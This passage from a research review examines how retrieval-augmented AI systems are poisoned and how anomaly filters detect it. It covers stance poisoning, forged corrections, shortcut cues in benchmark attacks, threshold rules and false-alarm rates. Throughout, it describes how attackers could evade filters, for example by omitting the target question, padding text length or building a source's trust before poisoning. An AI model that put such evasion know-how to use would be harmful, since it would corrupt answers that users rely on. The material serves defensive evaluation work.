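Källman and Sjödahl's master's thesis, *Vectorising Tabular Data for RAG and Vector Database Validation* (2026), uses documents closer to those of a real deployment. It concerns SVEA, an assistant for Swedish public-sector staff, and draws on 23,638 passages from government and municipal documents. Källman and Sjödahl generated poisoned passages containing either hate speech or instructions addressed to the model, then compared two general anomaly detectors with classifiers trained to recognise those kinds of content.

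The classifiers did best on their own, with an F1 of 59 out of 100 for injected instructions in the national government's documents. Combining them with anomaly detection in two stages saved time but made detection worse. If the first stage passes only outliers to the classifier, it can prevent some false alarms on legitimate documents, but it can't help the classifier catch more poisoned passages. A lower F1 would then mean that some poisoned passages had looked too ordinary to reach the classifier.

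This result counts against the first premise more than it may seem to, because an instruction addressed to a machine should be about the most conspicuous thing an attacker could put in a ministry's report. However, the result comes from a single thesis that used synthetic attacks, and Källman and Sjödahl list the languages their classifiers cover among its limitations.

### True documents, misleading selection

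In *Factual Yet One-Sided*, Yang, Dong and colleagues (2026) study an attack they call stance poisoning. The attacker picks a controversial question, such as whether shops should sell birth control without a prescription, and adds accurate documents that all argue for one side. Unlike the poisoned documents discussed so far, these contain no falsehoods or harmful instructions.

They prepared 588 such documents on 42 topics, half in favour and half against. Two annotators checked a sample of 252 and, after review, judged that every document was clearly one-sided and that the supplied sources supported every checkable claim.

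Yang and colleagues had a model answer 210 questions from the retrieved documents. A second model scored each answer +1 if it supported the proposal, −1 if it opposed it and 0 if it was neutral. The mean score was +0.04 with nothing planted. It rose to +0.12 when favourable planted documents made up an average of 6.4% of the debate material on a topic, and to +0.37 at 18.9%. A score of +0.37 means that the share of supportive answers exceeded the share of opposing ones by 37 percentage points. Planting opposing documents at the same two levels gave mean scores of −0.13 and −0.33.

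This happened without the attacker taking over the context. Even at the highest level, the attacker had planted, on average, fewer than two of the five passages the model read. Four other models shifted in the same directions, though the size of the shifts varied considerably.

Yang and colleagues also compared the planted documents with human-written ones from the same debates:

| | Human-written | Planted |
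|---|---|---|
| Documents | 1,478 | 588 |
| Median length in words | 66 | 66 |
| Shortest and longest | 0 and 361 | 45 and 82 |
| Median similarity to nearest neighbour | 0.772 | 0.798 |
| Near-duplicates | 6 | 0 |

By these measures, the extreme documents are the genuine ones. A filter that removed unusually short or long texts would catch only human-written documents, as long as it kept everything from 45 to 82 words long. A near-duplicate filter would flag six human-written entries, two of them blank, and none of the planted texts.

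Yang and colleagues argue that outlier filters may miss stance poisoning because the documents are accurate and on topic. They didn't run any such filter, so this is a prediction. However, the planted texts are suspiciously uniform in length, probably because a language model wrote them all. Slanted articles written by people might not share this feature.

Even a filter that removed some of the planted documents might not remove the bias. Yang and colleagues compared two ways of choosing five passages from the search results. One favours passages that differ in content, and the other aims for two supporting passages, two opposing and one neutral. When the planted documents opposed the proposals, the first method let slightly fewer of them through (0.90 per question instead of 0.99), but its answers leaned further towards the attacker's side, averaging −0.15 compared with +0.04. The difference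 was less clear when the planted documents supported the proposals.

Stance poisoning poses a basic problem for scoring documents for malice. A campaigner might upload the same texts as an attacker to a shared library because she believes them and thinks her colleagues should read them. The words, the embeddings and the effect on the answers would be identical, and no score calculated from the text can measure the difference in purpose. Upload records might help, for example by showing that one new account added seven articles on the same side of a debate in an afternoon.

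### Legitimate documents that stand out

The second premise, that legitimate documents rarely look suspicious, has been tested far less. Zhou and colleagues found that even when they planted no malicious passages, TrustRAG's first stage removed between 12% and 33% of the retrieved passages, depending on the benchmark and the embedding model. Without its check on word overlap, it removed about half, which is roughly what one would expect from a method that always divides the passages into two groups and discards one.

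Zhou and colleagues don't describe the passages they lost. Since the filter targets passages that resemble each other, many were probably repetitions of the same facts. In a company's files, such repetitions might be successive editions of a manual or several reports that quote the same press release, and the filter would remove them as a group.

No published evaluation of a retrieval filter appears to break down false alarms by type of document. The claims below about corrections, dissent, rare subjects and dialect are therefore mostly inferred from how the scores work.

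A genuine correction has to contradict the documents it corrects, and at first it may be the only document that does. The valve bulletin is in this position. Some filters use instructions that would count against it. TrustRAG's second stage, for example, prompts the model to leave out conflicting documents and prioritise the most consistent ones. It also prompts the model to leave out documents that give a specific answer without context, and many safety notices fit that description.

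The bulletin will stop being an outlier as the company revises its manuals. Once 30 bar is the usual figure, any manual that still gives 40 will stand out instead. The risk of a false alarm is therefore highest just after the correction appears, when the engineer is least likely to have heard about it from anyone else.

Dissenting findings may remain in the minority indefinitely, and they may also be wrong. Suppose nine trials find that a drug works and a tenth, equally careful, finds that it doesn't. A doctor asking about the drug should probably hear about the tenth trial, even if the other nine are right. A filter that keeps only the majority view would give her the likely answer but also the false impression that the evidence is unanimous.

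Research on these filters mostly assumes that genuine passages agree with each other. RAGSentinel's proof and the attention-based filter both depend on this assumption. It is reasonable for questions about who sang a song, but results on such questions can't show how the filters treat genuine passages that disagree.

Documents on rare subjects can resemble an attack because of the passages retrieved with them. If a corpus contains one good passage about an obscure pump, the search will fill the other four places with loosely related ones. The good passage will then score well above the rest, just as a lone planted passage does. The 1% false-alarm rate that Dahal and Xiong aimed for is an average, so errors could be concentrated on such questions. If one question in fifty had only one good passage, a detector could reject half of those questions and still meet its 1% target.

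Perplexity filters may also wrongly exclude specialised writing. Thornton gives typical GPT-2 perplexities of 20 to 40 for web text and 50 to 80 for technical documentation, but doesn't say where the figures come from. If they're about right, an operator who set a threshold of 45 based on ordinary web pages would exclude most technical documents.

The closest evidence on dialect and non-native writing is older and comes from filters built for other purposes. In *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?* (2022), Gururangan and colleagues examined a filter like the one OpenAI used to select training text for GPT-3 and found that it favoured articles from school newspapers in wealthier, better-educated and more urban parts of the United States. An anomaly score based on distance from a trusted collection could have a similar bias if the trusted documents all came from head office.

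In *GPT Detectors Are Biased against Non-Native English Writers*, Liang and colleagues found that detectors of machine-written text wrongly flagged more than half of a set of essays by non-native writers. This result does not transfer directly to RAG. Those detectors flag text that is too predictable, and the essays used a limited range of words. A perplexity filter for poisoned documents flags text that is too unpredictable, so it might pass the same essays. It is more likely to wrongly flag dialect spellings, unusual idioms or a paragraph in another language. Whether a writer gets flagged may therefore depend on how their text departs from standard English, and "non-native" is too broad a category to predict that.

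### The traces that crude attacks leave

The best argument for anomaly scores is that many attacks are easy to recognise, especially those that plant several similar texts. TrustRAG's first stage had F1 scores of at least 94 against five planted texts with all three embedding models, and Jiao and colleagues found that planted texts bunched together in nearly all their cases.

The resemblance among planted texts may also be hard to remove. Zhou and colleagues tried to make the texts differ in meaning, reasoning and style by varying the prompts used to generate them. With five texts per question on Natural Questions, the attack succeeded 8% of the time, compared with 1% for the original texts. But those figures are for the full TrustRAG system, so the second stage may have stopped attacks that the clustering missed.

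Automated optimisation can leave different traces. Thornton used an algorithm to adjust pairs of planted documents until their embeddings suited the target questions. A search based on embeddings alone retrieved both documents in 19 of 50 attacks, but a search that also considered matching words never retrieved both. The documents had suitable embeddings but too few of the words a relevant document would contain.

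Perplexity is a less reliable sign of planted text. Some of the planted texts that Zhou and colleagues examined had unusually high perplexity, but many fell within the normal range for clean text. Attackers who know which signal a filter uses can often weaken it, though this sometimes makes the attack less effective.

The strength of this defence depends on how many real attackers are careless, and the experiments can't settle that because the researchers wrote or generated the attacks themselves. If every attacker planted two similar texts, a favourable case that TrustRAG's first stage detects well, the Natural Questions results suggest it would flag about 92% of the planted passages. But it also removed about 12% of passages when nothing was planted. If one question in a thousand were attacked and each search returned five passages, the filter would flag about two planted passages and 620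 genuine ones per thousand questions.

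## How test sets overstate the link between anomaly and malice

Researchers who test these filters usually generate the poisoned documents themselves, and they tend to use one method for the whole test. If that method makes every planted text open with the same kind of sentence, or run to about forty words, a filter can score almost perfectly by detecting that feature, whatever the text claims. Machine-learning researchers call this a shortcut. The filter's score may then drop sharply when an attacker writes differently.

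The main evidence on shortcuts in this field comes from an October 2026 preprint by Kumar and Sahaym, who examine how researchers built their poisoned documents and how detection changes when the marks left by that process are gone.

### A question inside the answer

PoisonedRAG leaves the clearest mark. Its published code puts the target question at the front of every planted text to help the search find it. A forged valve document built this way would open with "What is the maximum working pressure of this valve?" and then give 60 bar.

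Genuine documents seldom repeat a user's question word for word. Kumar and Sahaym measured one released set of PoisonedRAG texts and found that all 500 poisoned passages contained the question, while none of the 9,500 genuine ones did.

A simple rule that flags any passage containing the question can therefore do well on this attack. Kumar and Sahaym built one as a baseline, using word overlap to break ties. On Natural Questions, it caught every planted passage and wrongly flagged 2.5% of the genuine ones. None of the published filters in the same test did as well. TrustRAG's clustering stage also caught every planted passage but removed 14.9% of the genuine ones, and RAGDefender missed 4.5% of the planted passages at the same 2.5% false-positive rate.

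In the valve problem, the rule would flag the forgery and pass the manufacturer's bulletin, but only because of the forgery's first sentence. Without that sentence, the page would still give the figure of 60 bar, but the rule would have nothing to flag. The rule might also flag the manufacturer's FAQ page, as BiRD might.

Zou and colleagues' public archive stores only the generated passages, and their code adds the question when it inserts them. So two teams can both say they tested against PoisonedRAG when one used texts with the question and the other used texts without it.

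### Two checks on a poisoned test set

Kumar and Sahaym propose two measurements that anyone can make before running a filter, using only the poisoned texts, the target questions and the genuine documents.

- Containment is the share of poisoned documents that include their target question as an unbroken string, ignoring capitals, punctuation and extra spaces.
- Length overlap is the share of poisoned documents whose word count falls between the 5th and 95th percentiles for genuine documents.

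Kumar and Sahaym argue that when a test set has a containment of 100% or a length overlap near zero, near-perfect detection is no evidence that the filter uses anything besides the question or the length.

Kumar and Sahaym tested this on four collections of between 21,000 and 33,530 documents: general passages for Natural Questions, medical abstracts, financial reports and legal contracts. Each collection had 100 target questions, and they used 40 of these for evaluation. All the filters screened the same ten candidates per question, so each condition covers about 400 passages per run. Seven of the ten defences are their re-implementations of published methods, and the other three are their own scorer at three thresholds. The Natural Questions poison is Zou and colleagues' original text with the question in front. For the other collections, Kumar and Sahaym generated new texts from the attack's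 template.

The table shows both checks for the PoisonedRAG attack and the share of planted passages that three scores missed at their chosen thresholds. The length score treats short passages as suspicious.

| Collection | Contain the question | Normal length | Missed by length alone | Missed by perplexity | Missed by RAGuard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 19% |
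| Medical | 100% | 0% | 0% | 6% | 0% |
| Financial | 100% | 91% | 100% | 100% | 15% |
| Legal | 100% | 0% | 99% | 55% | 8% |

On the medical collection, counting words caught every planted passage with no false alarms. RAGuard, the filter by Cheng and colleagues, also caught them all, but its perfect score means little because a word count can match it. The zero for legal documents arises because Kumar and Sahaym cut the contracts into pieces of exactly 150 words, so a text of almost any other length counts as abnormal.

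The same GPT-2 perplexity filter missed 6% of the poisoned documents in the medical collection and all of them in two other collections, including the financial one. Whether poisoned documents seem to read oddly therefore depends on which collection is tested.

Kumar and Sahaym attribute the contrast between the medical and Natural Questions results partly to how the poison was written. Their template produced stilted medical sentences, whereas Zou and colleagues used a language model to write fluent text. This can't fully explain the contrast, because the financial poison also came from a template and the filter missed all of it, even at a threshold loose enough to flag 5% of genuine passages. The filter may have missed it because financial reports are full of figures and fragments of tables, which GPT-2 predicts poorly, so the planted sentences were easier to predict than the genuine text.

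The recipe used to make planted documents can also put a filter at a disadvantage. When Thornton optimised the planted documents for *Semantic Chameleon*, the procedure kept their GPT-2 perplexity below 100, so a perplexity filter with a threshold of 100 would miss every one of them.

All the Natural Questions poison passes the length check, because genuine passages there range from about 8 to 195 words. But most of Zou and colleagues' texts have only 24 to 32 words, not counting the question, while the median genuine passage has 81. A score based only on length therefore ranks a planted text above a genuine one 86% of the time. The table shows this score missing every planted text because some genuine passages are shorter still, and the threshold falls among those. A test set can therefore pass both checks and still have a strong length cue, which is why Kumar and Sahaym publish the length-only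 AUROC next to the overlap figure.

The checks also do not reliably predict how a particular filter will behave. The predicted effect of removing a cue was wrong in 40 of 90 combinations of collection, attack and filter. Kumar and Sahaym claim only that the checks show which collections make detection look easy, and their evidence for that comes from just four collections.

### How common the problem is

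Kumar and Sahaym also read 21 published evaluations of defences and, where they could, inspected the released code or measured the released texts.

| Poisoned texts in the evaluation | Evaluations |
|---|---|
| Contain the target question | 8 |
| Lack the question but have an unusual length or repeated text | 5 |
| Use some other construction without the question | 2 |
| Construction impossible to determine | 6 |

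The first group includes TrustRAG and RAGDefender. One detector in the second group was tested on poisoned texts of 119 to 162 words mixed with genuine passages cut to exactly 100 words. Word count alone gives an AUROC of 0.999 on that test set. RAGuard and DRS are in the last group, so eight is a minimum.

A cue in the test set doesn't prove that a filter used it. The detector in the length example reads attention patterns inside the language model and may never have responded to length, but its near-perfect result would look the same either way.

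Twelve of the 21 evaluations gave no false-positive rate at the threshold they used. Ten of those omissions are clear from the survey's entries. The other two must come from three borderline cases: a system that isn't a detector, a paper with a partial figure, and a paper that gives only its target rate. Even ten would be a lot, because readers can't calculate a flag's likelihood ratio without the false-positive rate.

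Only three of the evaluations included a test in which the attack texts omitted the question, and none reported false positives for that test. In two of them, the filter's performance collapsed. The third is TrustRAG's. Its paper describes texts without the question as the default, but Kumar and Sahaym found that the released attack code always adds the question.

### Taking the question away

One way to check a test set is to delete a suspected cue from its malicious documents and see whether the filter still detects them. If the filter responds to the false claim or to some lasting feature of an attack, removing one sentence that doesn't contain the claim should make little difference. If detection falls sharply, it depended heavily on that sentence.

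Kumar and Sahaym ran this comparison on the poisoned passages for Natural Questions. They took each passage as Zou and colleagues' code inserts it and deleted only the question at the front. The search then retrieved 93% of the passages for their target questions, down from 99%.

| Filter | AUROC with question | AUROC without | Missed with question | Missed without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAGuard | 0.953 | 0.758 | 19.1% | 76.3% |
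| Perplexity | 0.773 | 0.729 | 100% | 100% |
| DRS | 0.539 | 0.450 | 85.4% | 93.0% |
| RAGDefender | none | none | 4.5% | 17.2% |
| TrustRAG, first stage | none | none | 0% | 7.0% |
| "Contains the question" rule | 1.000 | 0.718 | 0% | 88.2% |

RAGDefender and TrustRAG have no AUROC because they decide which passages to remove without giving each one a score.

RAGuard had the best ranking of the published filters, but it also lost the most when the question was removed. A flag from RAGuard multiplied the odds that a passage was poisoned by about 12 with the question and by about 4 without it. Its false-positive rate barely changed (6.5% with the question, 6.1% without), so it hadn't simply become more lenient.

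Opening a passage with a question could affect both of RAGuard's measurements, because the question makes the two halves of the passage read differently and brings the whole passage closer to the user's query.

This result comes from only 40 questions and a re-implementation, because Cheng and colleagues released no code. Re-implementations can go badly wrong. In an earlier draft, Kumar and Sahaym's version of DRS blocked most of the genuine documents because they had calibrated it on too few of them, an error they have since corrected. But both halves of the RAGuard comparison use the same version of the filter. To produce a fall this large, an error would have to depend on the question, which seems less likely than an error that makes the filter better or worse on every question.

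A defender of the usual test could argue, with some justification, that the question isn't an arbitrary mark, because the attacker needs it. When Kumar and Sahaym ranked the planted passages against the best genuine passages from Zou and colleagues' much larger collection, the top five contained an average of 4.79 planted passages when those passages included the question, and about half as many (2.40) when they didn't.

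Attackers can often succeed without including the question in their documents. Most of Zou and colleagues' attacks still worked without any added text, and other researchers have since published attacks that leave the question out because filters can detect it. A test that always includes the question therefore measures only how a filter handles attackers who include it.

Removing one cue doesn't always expose a shortcut. Deleting the question raised the miss rate of Kumar and Sahaym's scorer by 42 percentage points on the financial collection but by less than one point on the medical collection, where the planted texts were still conspicuously short. The medical result alone might have suggested that the scorer relied on the texts' content.

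The edited passages must also still work as an attack, which means the search must return them and they must contain the false claim. Otherwise, the comparison shows only that a broken attack is hard to detect. When Kumar and Sahaym removed both cues from the medical poison, the search returned only 18% of the planted passages. Their scorer missed all of those, so the miss rate alone would have made the attack look far more dangerous than it was.

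Their hardest version starts from a genuine passage, changes only the target fact and keeps the length within the normal range, like the forged bulletin that differs from the real one in a single number. On Natural Questions, the search still retrieved 86% of these passages, and Kumar and Sahaym's scorer missed 95% of them. Its AUROC was 0.518, so without the marks left by the recipe, the scorer could barely tell false documents from true ones.

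### Redundancy survives the test

TrustRAG's first stage is the main counter-example. Kumar and Sahaym ran its released code, unmodified, on all 100 Natural Questions targets, with five planted and five genuine passages for each. It removed 99.6% of the planted passages with the question and 98.0% without it. It also removed 12.2% of the genuine passages in both cases. RAGDefender's released code removed 88.4% and 83.0% of the planted passages.

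These filters compare the passages with one another and don't need the question, so not all published detection results depend on it.

PoisonedRAG also plants five similar passages for each question, and they remain just as similar to one another when the question is removed. Varying the number of planted texts tests whether a defense relies on this similarity, and TrustRAG's first stage fails when there is only one. Whether this reliance counts as a shortcut depends on whether attackers need several texts to succeed, and CorruptRAG suggests that they don't.

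A high removal rate can also come from an easy test. When Kumar and Sahaym kept only the top five passages, as TrustRAG's code normally does, all five were planted for 86 of the 100 questions. TrustRAG removed 99% of the planted passages and returned an empty context for 84 questions. Blocking the attack was useful, but for most questions there were no genuine passages to tell apart from the planted ones.

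RAG Security Bench, a larger benchmark presented in *Benchmarking Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Zhang, Xin and colleagues, 2025), gives a partial cross-check. It covers 13 attacks and seven defences, with 100 questions for each category of attack. On Natural Questions, the version of PoisonedRAG that has no access to the search component succeeded 62% of the time with no defence, 60% with a perplexity filter, 61% with a filter that checks the length of the embedding vector, and 5% with TrustRAG.

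This result agrees with Kumar and Sahaym's finding that perplexity does almost nothing against this poison, while a method that looks for redundancy helps a great deal. It can't show how much other filters depend on the poisoned text containing the exact question, because Zhang and colleagues also put the question in their PoisonedRAG texts. The benchmark is one of the eight in the survey's first group. The 5% also covers both of TrustRAG's stages, so clustering may not be the only cause.

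The benchmark's CorruptRAG results also need careful reading. The attack was designed to avoid redundancy by planting a single text, but the benchmark seems to have used five per question. Zhang and colleagues report a perfect retrieval F1 for CorruptRAG on HotpotQA with five passages retrieved, which is possible only if all five were planted and there were no other planted texts to find. TrustRAG cut the success of one version of the attack from 89% to 3%, but that test probably used redundant texts, so it doesn't show that TrustRAG can handle a single one.

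In the original Natural Questions collection, only one retrieved passage contains the right answer for most questions. In another experiment from the benchmark, Zhang and colleagues added five more genuine, relevant texts for each question, and PoisonedRAG's success rate fell from 62% to 11%.

The original collection therefore makes the attack look stronger than it would be where the right answer appears many times. It probably also makes redundancy filters look better. Five planted texts that agree with each other are easy to pick out when the genuine passages, unlike the eight valve manuals, rarely repeat one another.

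### The fall from 95% to 20%

Some practical advice about anomaly detection is based on a much smaller test. Innocent (2026) tells developers in *How to Secure RAG APIs* that document poisoning succeeds 95% of the time and that embedding anomaly detection reduces the success rate to 20%. The guide's opening summary presents both figures as general facts about RAG systems.

*Document poisoning in RAG systems* describes a home experiment in which aminerj ran a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B, on a local machine and planted three documents to change the answer to a question about a company's revenue. The genuine document gave $24.7 million. The planted ones gave $8.3 million and described it as a correction, with phrases such as "CFO-approved". Checking embeddings as documents entered the collection cut the attack's success rate from 95% to 20%, and combining this with four other defences cut it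 to 10%.

In a Hacker News discussion of the work, aminerj volunteered that the 95% came from a corpus of five documents and called this the best case for the attacker. Once added, the three planted documents made up more than a third of the collection.

The 95% is in line with other research, since PoisonedRAG did about as well against millions of genuine documents. The 20% is much less well supported. Five documents can't represent the variety of a real archive, and they offer few chances for a false alarm. The headline figures also don't include a false-positive rate, so we can't tell from them how many legitimate documents the same check would stop in a collection of fifty thousand.

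aminerj describes the signal as several documents that arrive together, have very similar embeddings and refer to one another. One commenter replied that legitimate documents often overlap too, and gave the example of an archive of interviews in which the same person makes the same point every time.

Innocent documents can resemble those in the revenue example even more closely. A company that really does restate its revenue may upload a press release, a revised report and a note from the board on the same afternoon. All three will give the new figure, contradict the old one and cite each other. aminerj's experiment contained no such documents. Kumar and Sahaym planned a test with legitimate updates but cut it from their study, and they list the failure to separate poison from genuine corrections among the study's limitations.

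## Turning a score into a decision to exclude

A filter needs a rule that converts its scores into decisions, and the rule can matter as much as the scores. A filter that gives nearly every poisoned document a higher score than the legitimate ones will still exclude nothing if its threshold is too high. Designers have set thresholds using clean documents, known attacks, the candidate set, or estimates of how much harm each kind of error does.

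### Percentiles and fixed cut-offs

One common rule sets the threshold at a percentile of the scores from a sample of trusted documents, so that the filter would flag only a small share of them. With 1,000 trusted documents and a target false-positive rate of 1%, the threshold goes just below the ten highest scores. The main advantage is that the operator doesn't need any examples of poisoned documents. But the miss rate remains unknown, and every poisoned document might score below the threshold.

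RAGuard, the filter by Cheng and colleagues, applies three tests and flags a document that fails any of them. In the version that Kumar and Sahaym tested, two of the tests flag the most extreme 2.5% of clean scores at one end of the range, and the third does so at both ends. With four cutoffs at 2.5% each, the intended false-positive rate is up to 10%.

Small samples make percentiles unreliable. Kumar and Sahaym set most of their thresholds on 200 clean documents or fewer, so the 99th percentile was the second-highest score in the sample. If the documents were independent, the false-positive rate would average 1%, but about one sample in twenty would give a rate above 2.3%. The documents came from only 20 questions, and passages about the same question tend to be alike, so the true uncertainty is probably greater.

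Conformal methods add a guarantee to the percentile rule. Given *n* clean documents, the filter calculates a p-value for each new document:

p-value = (1 + number of clean documents with an equal or higher score) / (n + 1)

The system excludes a document if its p-value is no higher than a chosen rate, such as 0.01. The chance of excluding a legitimate document is then at most 1%, whatever the score measures. The operator needs at least 99 clean documents to exclude anything at this rate, because with fewer, the smallest possible p-value is above 0.01.

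The guarantee assumes exchangeability, which means a new legitimate document is as likely as any document in the clean sample to have the highest score, the second highest, or any other rank. The valve bulletin may break this assumption if the clean sample is older than the bulletin. The guarantee also holds only on average over all legitimate documents, and it doesn't limit how many poisoned documents go undetected. To limit those, the operator would need a sample of poisoned documents exchangeable with the ones attackers will write next, and attackers can always write something different.

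Kumar and Sahaym list threshold rules for the defences they tested or surveyed, but none is conformal. The closest rules use ordinary percentiles of clean scores, which depend on much the same assumption as conformal thresholds. Kumar and Sahaym's comparison therefore gives no direct evidence of how conformal thresholds would perform against poisoned documents.

Other filters use fixed cut-offs. TrustRAG's first stage applies cut-offs of 0.88 and 0.25 to every collection, and the filter that looks for contradictions between passages uses 0.5. A fixed cut-off isn't tied to a target false-positive rate, so the operator can learn the rate only by measuring it.

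Kumar and Sahaym measured the rates that several rules produced on their four collections:

| Filter | Rule | Intended rate | Actual rate, average | Lowest and highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 99th percentile of clean scores | 1% | 0.3% | 0% and 0.5% |
| RAGuard | Three tests on clean scores | 10% | 9.8% | 6.5% and 11.5% |
| DRS | 99th percentile of clean scores | 1% | 10.3% | 3.5% and 15.4% |
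| TrustRAG, first stage | Fixed cut-offs | none | 24.4% | 1.4% and 66.5% |
| Contradiction filter | Fixed cut-off | none | 42.0% | 18.5% and 53.2% |

DRS wrongly flagged ten times as many documents as intended, even after Kumar and Sahaym corrected the calibration error in their version. They set its threshold using the top 50 clean documents for 20 questions, then applied it to the top ten for 40 other questions. The screened documents therefore differed from the clean sample in subject and in how well they matched their questions. Either difference could have raised the rate of wrong flags, and a conformal threshold would have had the same problem.

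TrustRAG's cut-offs excluded 1.4% of the legitimate medical passages but two-thirds of the financial ones, perhaps because financial reports reuse so much wording that genuine passages resemble a coordinated attack. On the Natural Questions collection, the contradiction filter excluded 46% of the legitimate passages and only 6.5% of the poisoned ones, so a passage it excluded was less likely to be poisoned than one it kept.

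### A cut-off for each question

Scores may not be comparable between questions, because passages on a narrow subject can lie closer together than passages on a broad one. RAGSentinel, by Quan and colleagues, therefore calculates a new cut-off for each question from the passages' consensus distances.

The calculation starts with R, the smallest radius that includes at least half the passages. With ten passages, R is the fifth-smallest distance. The method then enlarges it:

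adapted radius = R × (1 + 1/(1 + σ))

Here σ is the median absolute deviation (the median gap between the individual distances and their median) divided by the median distance. When the distances are nearly equal, σ is close to 0 and the radius is almost 2R, but it gets closer to R as the distances vary more.

Suppose the eight valve manuals have distances of 0.10, 0.12, 0.14, 0.16, 0.20, 0.24, 0.26 and 0.30, the bulletin has a distance of 0.90 and the planted page 1.00. R is 0.20, the median distance is 0.22 and the median absolute deviation is 0.08. That gives a σ of 0.36 and an adapted radius of 0.35, which includes all eight manuals and excludes the bulletin and the planted page.

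As Quan and colleagues describe the method, the adapted radius never affects which passages reach the model. After calculating it, RAGSentinel sorts the passages inside the radius by distance and keeps no more than half of the original number, rounded up. The adapted radius is never smaller than R, so it always includes at least that many passages, and RAGSentinel always keeps the nearest half. In this example, it keeps five manuals and discards the other three, the bulletin and the planted page.

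If none of the ten passages is poisoned, the false-positive rate is 50%. Even with four poisoned passages and a perfect ranking, the filter must drop one of the six legitimate ones. This doesn't contradict the proof by Quan and colleagues, which concerns whether the context is free of poisoned passages, not how many legitimate ones it keeps.

### Tuning on a known attack

Gao and colleagues set BiRD's threshold using poisoned documents rather than clean ones. They scored PoisonedRAG texts planted in the MS MARCO benchmark, examined the distribution of scores, and chose 2.5. This method can keep the miss rate low for the attack in the sample, but it doesn't control the false-positive rate.

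They then applied the same threshold to a prompt-injection attack that they hadn't used for tuning. BiRD had a lower attack success rate than three other defences, and Gao and colleagues conclude that the threshold generalises well. However, their comparison leaves out the undefended system, so the table adds its results from elsewhere in the paper. All figures are attack success rates on MS MARCO with Qwen2.5-7B as the answering model.

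| Retriever | PoisonedRAG, no defence | PoisonedRAG, BiRD | Injection, no defence | Injection, BiRD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ANCE | 86% | 17% | 26% | 22% |
| Contriever | 85% | 24% | 26% | 27% |
| DPR | 88% | 27% | 26% | 25% |

The threshold worked well against the attack used to choose it but had almost no effect on the other. BiRD performed best only because the other defences were no better than no defence. Two of them roughly doubled the injection attack's success rate or more, to between 50% and 71%.

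The threshold also excluded useful documents. With ANCE, clean accuracy fell from 81% to 59%. Gao and colleagues report only attack success and accuracy for the injection attack, so it is unclear whether a different threshold would have stopped it or whether BiRD's score can't distinguish the attack's documents from others.

### Requiring two detectors to agree

A filter can reduce wrongful exclusions by removing a document only when two detectors flag it. Suppose each detector has a false-positive rate of 5% and a miss rate of 10%, and their errors are independent. The filter then wrongly excludes 0.25% of legitimate documents, but its miss rate rises to 19%. Both changes are smaller the more often the detectors err on the same documents.

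*SeCon-RAG* (Si, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) uses this rule in the first of two filtering stages. One detector groups similar documents by their embeddings. The other uses a language model to extract each document's entities, purpose and relationships, then rate how closely they resemble those of ten documents that the researchers had checked by hand. It flags documents with low ratings. Ten documents can't represent a large collection, so this detector would probably exclude far too much if used alone.

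The published description of the clustering detector contradicts itself. According to the text, the detector flags documents that are too close to the centre of their group, but the formula selects those that are too far away. This may be a misprint, but a developer who followed the formula would build a filter that lets tight groups of planted texts through.

Under the agreement rule, an attacker also has to fool only one detector. For example, the clustering detector is likely to miss a single planted text, and a flag from the other detector would then have no effect.

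Si and colleagues found that accuracy varied by no more than 2% when they moved the clustering threshold between 0.86 and 0.90 and the other threshold between 0.2 and 0.4. They credit the agreement rule for this stability. Another possible reason is the second stage, in which a language model checks the retrieved documents for conflicts with the question, one another and its own knowledge. On HotpotQA at the highest level of poisoning, the attack succeeded 8% of the time against the full system and 56% without the second stage. The second stage may therefore have corrected many of the first stage's errors, whichever thresholds it used.

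### Weighing a miss against a wrongful exclusion

A threshold can also come from what the errors cost. Let p be the probability that a document is malicious, given everything the filter has measured. Admitting the document has an expected cost of p times the cost of a miss. Excluding it has an expected cost of (1 − p) times the cost of a wrongful exclusion. Exclusion costs no more than admission when

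p × cost of a miss ≥ (1 − p) × cost of a wrongful exclusion

Let r be the cost of a miss divided by the cost of a wrongful exclusion. Dividing both sides by the cost of a wrongful exclusion gives

p × r ≥ 1 − p, and therefore p ≥ 1/(1 + r)

| r | Exclude when p is at least |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 |
| 5 | 0.17 |
| 10 | 0.09 |
| 20 | 0.05 |

Kumar and Sahaym credit the rule to Charles Elkan's *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (2001). They use these four ratios as illustrations and leave the actual choice of ratio to whoever is responsible for the system. No other defence in their survey bases its threshold on the harm errors would cause.

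Their version assumes that the costs depend on where the system is used and are the same for every document. In the valve case, the costs differ between documents. Suppose admitting the forgery would cost 100 units, wrongly excluding one of the eight manuals would cost 1, and wrongly excluding the bulletin would cost 80. For a manual, r is 100, so the filter should exclude it once the probability of malice reaches 1%. For the bulletin, r is 1.25 and the threshold is 44%. A single threshold can't suit both, and the filter has no advance information about which document is irreplaceable.

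Kumar and Sahaym also vary the threshold by document source. They multiply r by a trust factor that ranges from 0.25 for a source with an excellent record to 20 for one with a very poor record. If r is 10, the threshold is 29% for the best sources and 0.5% for the worst. An attacker could exploit this by building a good record first. In a simulation, it took 19 confirmed poisoned documents to bring such a source back to neutral. Their other experiments can't show whether trust helps detection, because the source labels in the test data revealed exactly which documents were poisoned.

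The cost rule needs a probability, and most anomaly scores aren't probabilities. A perplexity of 45 or a consensus distance of 1.68 isn't the probability that a document is malicious. The scores have to be calibrated, so that about 20% of the documents with a score of 0.2 are poisoned.

Kumar and Sahaym trained their own scorer to estimate this probability, then compared the cost-based threshold with a fixed threshold of 0.5 in 26 test conditions. In five of them, r was 1, which makes the two thresholds identical. In ten of the other 21, the thresholds gave the same decision on every document. Outside the legal collection, they never differed on more than seven of 2,000 decisions.

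They agreed so often because the scorer put nearly every document close to 0 or 1, where the exact threshold makes no difference. Kumar and Sahaym attribute this to obvious cues in the poisoned texts and conclude that such tests can't show whether one threshold is better than another.

The choice of threshold mattered more on the legal collection. With the planted texts padded to disguise their length, the cost-based threshold cut the miss rate from 6.3% to 3.6% but raised the false-positive rate from 4.1% to 8.1%.

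### When poisoned documents are rare

A flag is weak evidence that a document is poisoned when poisoning is very rare, even if the filter is fairly accurate. Stefan Axelsson applied this point to network security in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000), and the same arithmetic applies to documents.

Suppose a system retrieves 100,000 documents, of which 100 are poisoned, and the filter misses 10% of those. It flags 90 poisoned documents. The number of legitimate documents it flags depends on the false-positive rate:

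| False-positive rate | Legitimate documents flagged | Precision | Questions losing a legitimate document |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 4,995 | 1.8% | 40% |
| 1% | 999 | 8.3% | 10% |
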